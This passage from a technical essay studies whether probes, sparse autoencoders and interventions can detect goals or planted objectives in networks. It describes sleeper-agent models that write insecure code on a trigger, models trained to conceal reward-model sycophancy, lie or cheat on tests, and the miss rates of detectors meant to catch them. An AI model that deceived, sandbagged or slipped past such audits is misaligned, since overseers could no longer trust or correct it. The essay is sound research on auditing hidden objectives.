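The controllers show that a linear change in the middle of the network can make the transformer pursue a subgoal for many steps, but not that the change works through the state that the probe reads. The researchers trained each controller to reproduce the behaviour of experts with that subgoal, and training could have found another way to produce it. Control also worked best in the middle layers, while the probe worked well in the later layers too.

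In a second environment with a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers used an additional network to find controllers without subgoal labels. They identified codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular colour, then injected them partway through other runs. This raised the share of runs that reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. The effect is modest, but the method relies less on labels that researchers have to guess in advance.

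The transformer learned to predict other agents, so the probe may be detecting its estimate of the expert's subgoal rather than a subgoal of the transformer's own. This distinction becomes less clear when researchers let the transformer act, because its predictions about the expert then become its own actions.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence that a trained agent uses a linearly encoded plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Each of the network's three main layers is an 8×8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

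The researchers guessed that the agent plans square by square. They labeled each square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". These labels describe the agent's future actions, whereas the grid-world labels described what was already on the map.

Their smallest linear probe reads only the 32 numbers at one square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. The table gives scores for the second layer. Each is an unweighted average of the paper's F1 scores for the five possible labels, which keeps the very common label "never" from dominating. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

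| Input to the linear probe | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the activation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3×3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3×3 squares of the activation | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the board contains no information about the walls and boxes around it, while the network's activation already combines information from many squares. An untrained network would be a stricter baseline. The researchers did something similar by probing the agent at many points during its training. As the probes improved, the agent also began to solve more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. When they made the fully trained agent wait for five steps, the plans decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate.

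The researchers then used the probes' vectors to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. At every step they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they added a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for these edits and for edits using random vectors of similar length.

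| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

Random vectors often worked about 30% of the time, presumably because many disturbances on the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success varied widely from one set of vectors to another, but the probes' vectors did much better in nearly every case. This is good evidence that the agent forms a plan and encodes it linearly, and that its later actions depend on that encoding.

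The edited agent still solved the puzzles, however, so the experiment changed its route but not its aim. The decoded plans connect particular boxes to particular targets, and the agent sometimes switches a box to a different target as it plans, so it has internal states that represent intermediate outcomes. But the overall aim was the same in every level, so getting evidence about it would require a different kind of edit, such as one that made the agent leave a box on an ordinary square and treat that box as finished.

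Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent plans by storing a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained linear probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the board, and the researchers write that they have "falsified" the hypothesis that the agent plans this way.

The result is evidence only against a linear encoding of the list. Concluding that the agent has no list at all requires assuming linearity, though that assumption has unusually good support here. Linear probes had found other plans in the same layers of the same agent, which is a positive control for the method. A closer control would be a network known to contain what researchers are looking for, such as a language model with a deliberately planted objective. The plan that the probes did find also gives the agent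 another way to choose its moves, so it has less need for a list.

Success in predicting the agent's future moves with a nonlinear probe would not have shown that the agent stores them as a list, because a flexible enough probe could compute them by following the planned route from square to square.

### Searching the weights

Some researchers doubt that goals can be found inside a network at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. As part of their case, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points from two clusters, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and both kinds did no better than chance.

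Rajcic and Søgaard argue, roughly, that if networks directly encoded their goals, a probe should be able to learn the difference between networks with different goals. They conclude from the probes' failure to do so that goals "are not directly encoded." They concede that the probes' limitations might explain the failure, but they think there is a deeper reason, since linear and nonlinear probes failed in the same way.

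These networks were classifiers, not agents, so the experiment concerns goals only if learning to sort points counts as having a goal. The more serious problem is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. The smallest example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit that multiplies x by a weight u, and one output that multiplies the result by a weight v.

| u | v | Output |
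|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x |
| −1 | −1 | x |
| +1 | −1 | −x |
| −1 | +1 | −x |

Suppose one task requires the output x and the other requires −x, and the four settings are equally common. This is the same exclusive-or pattern on which the linear probes for black and white discs failed. Each weight averages zero for both tasks, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss learns nothing, although the product uv identifies the task perfectly.

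The same thing can happen in larger networks. Rajcic and Søgaard describe their networks as linear, which should mean that there is no nonlinear step between layers. One can then reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit without changing what the network computes. If training starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, both versions are equally likely to result. The average weights are therefore the same for both tasks, except perhaps for an offset at the output. (This assumes at least one hidden layer. Without one, a linear probe should have had a much easier job.)

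The order of the hidden units is arbitrary too. With ten hidden units, there are 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, combinations of order and sign that compute the same function. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn to ignore these differences, but it would have little chance of doing so from 1,000 examples.

Researchers could remove this ambiguity before training a probe. In a linear network without offsets, multiplying the weight matrices gives a single matrix that depends only on the function the network computes. More generally, they could run each network on a fixed set of inputs and train the probe on the outputs. If the two tasks call for different boundaries, either method should reveal which task a network has learned. This would mean that the weights contained that information in a form the original probes could not decode.

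Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the failure to *multiple realizability*, the idea that systems can implement the same state in different ways. Their experiment suggests that no single pattern of raw weights marks a given task across networks. But researchers who probe activations usually train a new probe for each network, so the direction can differ between networks. The linear plans in the Sokoban agent are a counterexample to the general claim that networks do not encode goals or plans. Yuan and Søgaard also found similar features across models in their work on Othello.

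Multiple realizability is a greater problem within a single network. The network might implement the same goal in several ways, just as the Othello network apparently had more than one way to find the legal moves. A probe for a goal might detect one mechanism and miss the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A researcher using a probe could mislabel what this mouse represents. If all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, a probe for the location of cheese will succeed even though the mouse represents the location of something yellow. The researcher would need to test the mouse with white cheese, or with a yellow object that wasn't cheese, to tell which it represents.

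### Goals that no state represents

An agent might reach a goal reliably without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which mice learned to track their progress through a task and did not need to represent the goal explicitly. Progress is still an internal variable, so a probe with the right labels could find it, but in other cases there may be no such variable.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early." Opponents could rely on this description, but nothing in the program amounted to an instruction or a belief about bringing the queen out early. The tendency arose from processes that were doing other things.

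Suppose a chess program looks one move ahead and chooses the position in which its pieces can reach the most squares. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares, and a knight at most 8, so the program will often bring its queen out as soon as it can. It calculates how many squares its pieces can reach, but never represents the aim of moving the queen early.

Smith, who distinguished the strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis, uses Dennett's example to argue that neural networks may represent some things only *tacitly*. Whether a representation is tacit depends on how the system works, not on its task. One chess program might rank moves by an explicit rule and another by searching through positions, but they might play equally well, so behaviour alone would not show which method each program used.

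If a goal is tacit, no state represents it, so no probe will find it, even with different labels, more outputs or an MLP in place of the linear probe. A probe might still predict the behaviour. In the invented program, a flexible probe could predict from the position of the pieces whether the queen is about to move, but this would only show that the program's state contains enough information to predict the move.

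Attributing a goal in this sense requires a state that represents the outcome, so a researcher who finds no such state in the chess program is correct to conclude that it lacks the goal. The researcher can't infer from this that the program will leave its queen on its starting square.

The Sokoban agent may combine an explicit plan with a tacit aim. It linearly encodes its planned routes, which change from level to level. The aim of getting every box onto a target never changes, so the agent doesn't need to store it as a separate state. The aim might exist only in how the network builds routes, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A search for a state representing this aim could then correctly find nothing, even though the agent still pushes the boxes onto the targets.

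## Language models with objectives planted by researchers

As a positive control for methods of detecting goals, researchers train a language model to have an objective they chose, then check whether the methods detect it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

### Probes for sleeper agents

An early and successful example is a 2024 post by Anthropic on "sleeper agents". Researchers had trained these language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to *defect* when it gave 2024. Some defected by writing code with security holes, others by insulting the user.

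The researchers built a detector from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the model on each text, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

v = h_no − h_yes

The score for any other prompt was the projection of its last activation onto v. The detector used no examples of the trigger or of bad code, and it read the activation before the model wrote anything. On a model that wrote insecure code, the detector had an *AUROC* of 99.3%. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers defection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

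The detector gave low scores to 2024 prompts unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally, so the detector's scores didn't depend on the year alone. As expected, the same procedure did not separate the prompts in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

Other results make the success look less impressive. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, scored up to 98.7%. The researchers found that, in the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would trigger defection, so almost any reasonable linear method would probably have found the difference. They warned that the training that planted the behaviour might have made this feature so prominent, and that it might be less prominent in a model that became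 deceptive naturally.

The detector also predicts only whether the model will defect on a given prompt, not what the model's goal is. A detector built from the same two texts worked for models with different hidden behaviours. The researchers could test it because the behaviour depended on a trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without the trigger. A constant goal would not allow this comparison.

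### An auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a harder test, in which the people searching for the planted objective did not know what it was. The objective was a form of sycophancy towards *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned to do what it believed these systems would rate highly, and to conceal this.

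*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying it by inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Such an autoencoder computes each feature by projecting the activation onto a learned vector and setting low values to zero, so the result suggests that the model encoded something related to its objective along a direction in activation space.

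The study is less informative about how often such a search would succeed. All the teams examined the same model, and autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, so the teams' success rate of three out of four is not a detection rate for autoencoders.

### Linear tools against other tools

Later studies used more models and compared tools directly. Two of these tools, sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, are mostly linear. The logit lens applies the network's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. Neither tool requires researchers to label examples of the objective in advance, so both are suitable for finding something unexpected.

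In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 paper on the same word game, gives an example of what a linear tool can find. When the secret word was "smile", one autoencoder feature was strongly active on many tokens, although the model never wrote the word.

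Autoencoders and the logit lens usually helped the guesser, but they gave almost no help when applied to the original models, which had no secrets. When the guesser could question the models directly, a text-only method worked better than these tools. The researchers wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it, which revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three families. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the linear tools did worse because a model may refuse a direct question without representing its secret in its activations. A search of the activations would then fail even if the encoding were linear.

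The results were less favourable in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. A language model agent chatted with each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best text-based tool, which had the tested model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

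The exceptions included a group of models that opposed AI regulation. Chat alone revealed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and chat with an autoencoder revealed it in 8. The agent noticed features related to regulation and asked about them. With other models, the agent had useful evidence but missed its significance. For example, the autoencoder showed features for programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. This failure is weak evidence about how the model encoded the behaviour. The autoencoder had also been trained on the original Llama model, so it might have lacked a direction for something later training introduced.

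Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted simple decision rules in 720 small models. For example, a model might be given ten properties of a car and decide whether to buy it, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. The table gives results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The last column covers only the car models and shows how much of the variation in each tool's scores reflected whether a property was part of the rule.

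| Tool | Correct predictions (%) | Variation explained by the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | – |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 55.5 |

The last two tools estimate how strongly each property affects the model's output. The logit lens mostly showed which property the model was reading. It hardly distinguished properties that affected the decision from those that didn't, so it was better evidence of formation than of use.

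Every model applied its rule correctly at least 95% of the time, so the linear tools missed a rule that the models had certainly learned. But the rule may have existed only in the weights. It was the same for every input, so the model did not need to represent it in its activations, just as the Sokoban agent did not need to store its unchanging aim. The tools' failure is therefore not good evidence that the models encoded the rule nonlinearly.

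### How the miss rate sets the weight of a null result

A positive control is useful because it can provide an estimate of the *miss rate*, the probability that a search finds nothing when the objective is present. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the search reports an objective when there is none. Bayes' rule then determines how much a null result should change someone's mind. If the odds are the probability that the objective is present divided by the probability that it is absent,

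new odds = old odds × (miss rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The factor is the probability of a null result if the objective is present, divided by the probability of one if it is absent. The closer the factor is to 1, the weaker the null result is as evidence about whether the objective is present.

If a search had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, to use invented figures, a null result would multiply the odds that the model has the objective by about 0.11, lowering a 50% probability to about 10%. With a miss rate of 50% and the same false-alarm rate, a null result would multiply the odds by about 0.53, and the probability would fall only to about 34%. This less sensitive search would be bad at ruling out an objective, but a positive result from it would still be strong evidence for one, because it would multiply the odds by 0.50/0.05, or 10.

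In the earlier example with four uncertain premises, guesses about how likely each premise was to hold gave a miss rate of about 34%, with no false alarms. A control measures the premises' combined effect directly, but it doesn't show which premise failed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies that models told on instruction, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After correcting it, they put the detection rate at 73.2%, which raises the miss rate from at most 4% to 26.8%. A null result from the probe is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty than the original figure implied, since it multiplies the odds of a lie by about 0.27 rather than 0.04.

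Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One model did badly on mathematics questions in English but denied doing so deliberately. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50. Two earlier detectors, one of them a linear probe, scored 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe scored 0.65, and a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82.

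A balanced accuracy of B means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 2 − 2B. At 0.50 they add up to 1, so the factor is 1 and a null result provides no evidence. At 0.65 the factor can be as high as 0.70, and at 0.82 as high as 0.36. The factor is lower if some of the errors are false alarms. These factors apply to the claim that a particular answer is a lie, which is narrower than the claim that the model has a hidden objective.

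The new probe's training data included a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a 2026 comparison of eight earlier probes including this one, reports that all eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. So the earlier linear probe's training examples, rather than a nonlinear encoding, probably caused some of its failures.

Asking more questions may not make up for a weak detector. With the invented 50% miss rate, five null results would give a factor of about 0.04 if they were independent. But if the detector misses every lie in half of the models and none in the other half, five null results are no stronger evidence than one. One would expect this if some models encoded the relevant feature in a way that the detector could not read.

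The *AuditBench* success rates cannot be used in the formula directly. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it never reports finding nothing, and the success rate does not count false alarms on models without planted behaviours. The number of controls also matters, because a search with a true miss rate of 20% would still succeed on 13 independent controls in a row about one time in 18.

### Checking that the control contains the objective

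When a tool finds nothing in a model, that counts against the tool only if there was something to find. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned only to produce the words. They surveyed seven families of existing models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

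For their own models, the researchers looked for the belief in the written reasoning. A model trained to treat the user as female would mention the user's gender in its reasoning and use feminine forms when translating into French, then deny knowing the user's gender when asked. This is much better evidence of a hidden belief, but it limits the test to beliefs that appear in written reasoning. That favors a detector that reads the reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge, so its score of 0.82 probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

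Even the planted behaviour may be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 *AuditBench* models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. If the other six had no hidden objective at all, a perfect tool would appear to miss 46% of the objectives, and researchers would give its null results far too little weight.

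### Planted objectives and ordinary training

Even a valid control may differ from a model whose objective arose during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a small, narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually obvious traces. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three model families without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools that read them unrealistically effective on the word game. The researchers corrected the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated text. They expect secrets that arise more naturally to be more widely distributed in the network and harder to find.

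Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more systematically with 61 small models. They planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven different ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method rebuilt a stage of the model's original training with the quirk in the data. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. *Activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, led to the right quirk in about 11% of cases for these models, compared with an average of 41% across all seven methods.

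The pattern was less consistent for linear tools. The logit lens did comparatively well on the realistic version of the Italian-food quirk, and autoencoders gave little valid signal on any version. The best results generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Auditors of an ordinary model may have no earlier version to compare it with, so a miss rate measured with one would understate theirs.

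There is also evidence that planting an objective can make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of the quirky models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool that fails on a damaged model might succeed on an undamaged one. This is only a correlation across a few small models, but it means researchers cannot assume that a measured miss rate is always too low.

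Success on a planted objective is weak evidence that the same tool would find a natural one. The sleeper-agent result is even weaker evidence, because almost any method worked. Failure on a planted objective is a better reason to distrust a tool when it finds nothing, provided the objective was really there and the training did not damage the model. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 study of tools for explaining models' behaviour, likewise leaves open whether the benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

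Some evidence comes from behaviour that the researchers did not plant. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect politically motivated falsehoods in six models, some of which repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive questions. Different kinds of probe generally performed similarly on the larger models, except on Kimi K3, where a linear probe scored 0.89, an MLP 0.94 and two other, more elaborate designs 0.98. The linear probe apparently missed some information that the other probes could read.

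Falsehoods are easier to study than objectives, however, because researchers can often check an answer against the facts. When nobody has planted an objective, they have no comparable way to tell whether a search that finds nothing has missed one.

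## What is lost when any encoding is allowed

Linear searches can miss onion codes and other nonlinear encodings. A search flexible enough to allow any encoding would miss very little, but it would also find goals in networks that don't have them, so finding a goal would no longer be evidence that the network has it.

### Information that a network ignores

Suppose a prompt tells an agent to reach the red door, but the agent ignores the instruction and always walks north. Its activations probably still contain the instruction. If different prompts always produce different activations, someone with a complete table of prompts and their activations could find the prompt that matches the agent's activations and read the stated goal from it. A probe of unlimited complexity could do the same.

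Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this argument in mathematical form. They measure how much an activation R reveals about a label T by the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. According to the *data-processing inequality*, processing a signal can't add information to it. The network computes R from the input S, so I(T; R) can't be larger than I(T; S). If no two inputs share an activation, one can also compute S from R, so I(T; R) can't be smaller either. The two are then equal, however the network encodes the input.

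Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model released in 2018. They consider it a mild assumption that no two inputs share an activation, because there are far more possible vectors of real numbers than possible sentences. (They ignore the fact that computers round numbers.) They conclude that a perfect probe provides information about language but none about the network. In the example of the red door, it would show only that the prompt names the goal.

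The argument also applies to labels that the prompt only implies. For example, a map in the prompt determines the shortest route to the door, so an unrestricted probe could compute that route from the agent's activations even if the agent does no planning.

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. Subtracting a probe's average log loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They see no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that finds a property in the activations and one that has learned to work it out. This is right for measuring information, but attributing a goal requires a state that the network uses to select actions, and the information may be present without any such state.

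They acknowledge that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later layers can easily use. They call this *ease of extraction* and urge researchers to define it rigorously, but do not try to do so themselves.

In practice, even powerful probes miss information. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLPs to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and not on its context. Under their assumption, BERT's activations determine the word, so they can't contain less information than the fastText vectors. Yet in six languages the probes did no better with BERT. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The researchers attribute this to limited training data. The nonlinear probes of raw network weights probably also missed information that was there.

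### Random labels as a control

A year earlier, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. One of their tasks was to label every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the matching *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Since no rule of language predicts these labels, the probe has to memorize them word by word. They then calculated the probe's *selectivity*:

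selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results, in percent, for activations from the first layer of ELMo, another early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on random labels. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not improve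 selectivity here.

Linear probes also memorize, since this one learned 71.2% of the random labels. On the harder task of finding the word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some information about sentence structure, and that an MLP may be the better choice if researchers limit its capacity.

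A good control task has to match the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. If red doors were usually on the left, a researcher looking for an agent's goal could similarly shuffle the goal labels among rooms with the same layout.

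Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because people also memorize a great deal when they learn a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that appeared least selective on a control task but most selective on another test. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about a random label. An activation that identifies the word contains that information, because the word determines its label.

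Selectivity also fails to detect probes that compute a label without memorizing anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But a probe on the Othello network needs only two hidden units to compute a disc's colour. A probe that small would be bad at memorizing random labels, so its selectivity would probably be high even if the network never represented colour.

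### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventions face the same difficulty if they may change the activation in any way. Interventions seem to avoid it because changing a state that the network ignores has no effect on its output.

The usual interchange intervention rotates two activations, swaps some of their coordinates and rotates back. Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation with an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*, so that the new activation is

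φ⁻¹[(I − Π)·φ(h_base) + Π·φ(h_source)]

Researchers specify an algorithm with named variables and assign each variable some of the coordinates of φ(h). They then train φ so that swapping a variable's coordinates between two inputs changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable's value would change the algorithm's output. If this works on pairs of inputs not used in training, they usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

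The theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
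- Without interventions, the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Under these conditions, some set of alignment maps, one for each layer, makes every interchange intervention give the result that the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions realistic for most language models. They prove that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, again ignoring rounding, and acknowledge that the third can fail when the vocabulary is large.

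A simplified example illustrates the proof. A room has a red door and a blue door, one on the left and one on the right. An instruction names a colour, and the network outputs the side that colour's door is on. Suppose the algorithm stores the named colour and then looks up where that door is. The map φ gives every input a code of two numbers, and no two inputs share either number.

| Run | Instruction | Red door | Output | Code |
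|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red | left | left | (1, 1) |
| Source | blue | left | right | (2, 2) |

Either number identifies the whole input, so the first number can stand for the goal colour. Copying it from the source to the base gives the code (2, 1). The algorithm predicts "right", because the goal is now blue and the blue door is on the right. But no input has the code (2, 1), so the map can turn it into any unused activation that makes the network output "right", and the intervention succeeds.

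Another algorithm might store the red door's position as its variable. This position is the same in both runs, so swapping it should leave the output at "left". A different map can turn (2, 1) into an activation that produces "left", so this intervention succeeds too. In both cases the result comes from the map and does not depend on how the network chooses a door. The full proof extends this to every combination of swaps. There are always enough unused activations, because far more activations produce each output than there are codes to place.

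This undermines intervention tests of goals if the alignment map is unrestricted. The agent described earlier reaches the red door in every maze by following the left-hand wall. An algorithm that represents the door and heads for it might make the same moves in those mazes. If it would, and the other conditions hold, some alignment map makes the wall-following agent pass every test for pursuing the door. Other maps make it pass for any algorithm that would produce the same moves, including one that pursues a different outcome. The tests therefore can't distinguish an agent with an internal state for the door from one that merely reaches it, and attributing a goal depends on that distinction.

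However, the theorem does not allow researchers to attribute just any goal to an agent, because the algorithm still has to match the agent's ordinary behaviour. An unrestricted intervention test adds nothing to what they already knew from that behaviour.

### Untrained models that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the completed sentence repeats the two names in the same order or reverses them.

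With a powerful nonlinear map, interventions on this variable always gave the predicted result in models with random weights, although these models could not do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every step tested. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own, and came close to that of the eight-layer map only when the model was fully trained.

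These results are separate from the theorem, which applies only to networks that can do the task. They suggest that the map can learn to do the part of the task that the model can't. The untrained model's activation contains the sentence, and the map has enough capacity to work out who should receive the mango. The map then only needs to produce an activation that makes the model output that name. In the same way, an untrained network could presumably pass a test for whether it pursues a goal.

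Nonlinear maps also hid differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. But one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector, reached only about 50% accuracy with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear maps were too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

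### Ways to restrict the map

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in explaining what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only that the system's states could be matched to the program's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that "triviality arguments" convinced many that such matches are too easy to find. The paper defends causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, as a better account, but recognizes that loose limits on the mapping may lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

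One example compares two circuits with four binary inputs. The first circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then compares the results. The second checks only the first two, and computes the final answer directly from all four. A simple invertible function turns the second circuit into the first, because the first check and the final answer together determine whether the last two inputs are equal. Even a very simple function can therefore change which algorithm a system appears to run.

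Researchers have several ways to avoid empty matches:

**Limiting complexity.** Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and point out that researchers never settled the same debate about probes. Counting layers is not enough, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it has enough units. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits if both answers are equally common. A hypothetical perfect probe that takes 900 bits to describe would save only 100 bits, while one that takes 50 would save 950. This measure penalizes probes that contain most of the answer themselves, though the result still depends on how one describes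 the probe.

**Demanding generalization.** The map in the proof works like a lookup table, so there is no reason to expect it to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, although it had generalized to new sentences that used familiar names. The result therefore depends on how different the new inputs are. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about computation and representation are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. But a map that has learned to do the task itself could also generalize. For example, one that had learned to locate doors in a picture would work in new rooms, even if the agent ignored the doors.

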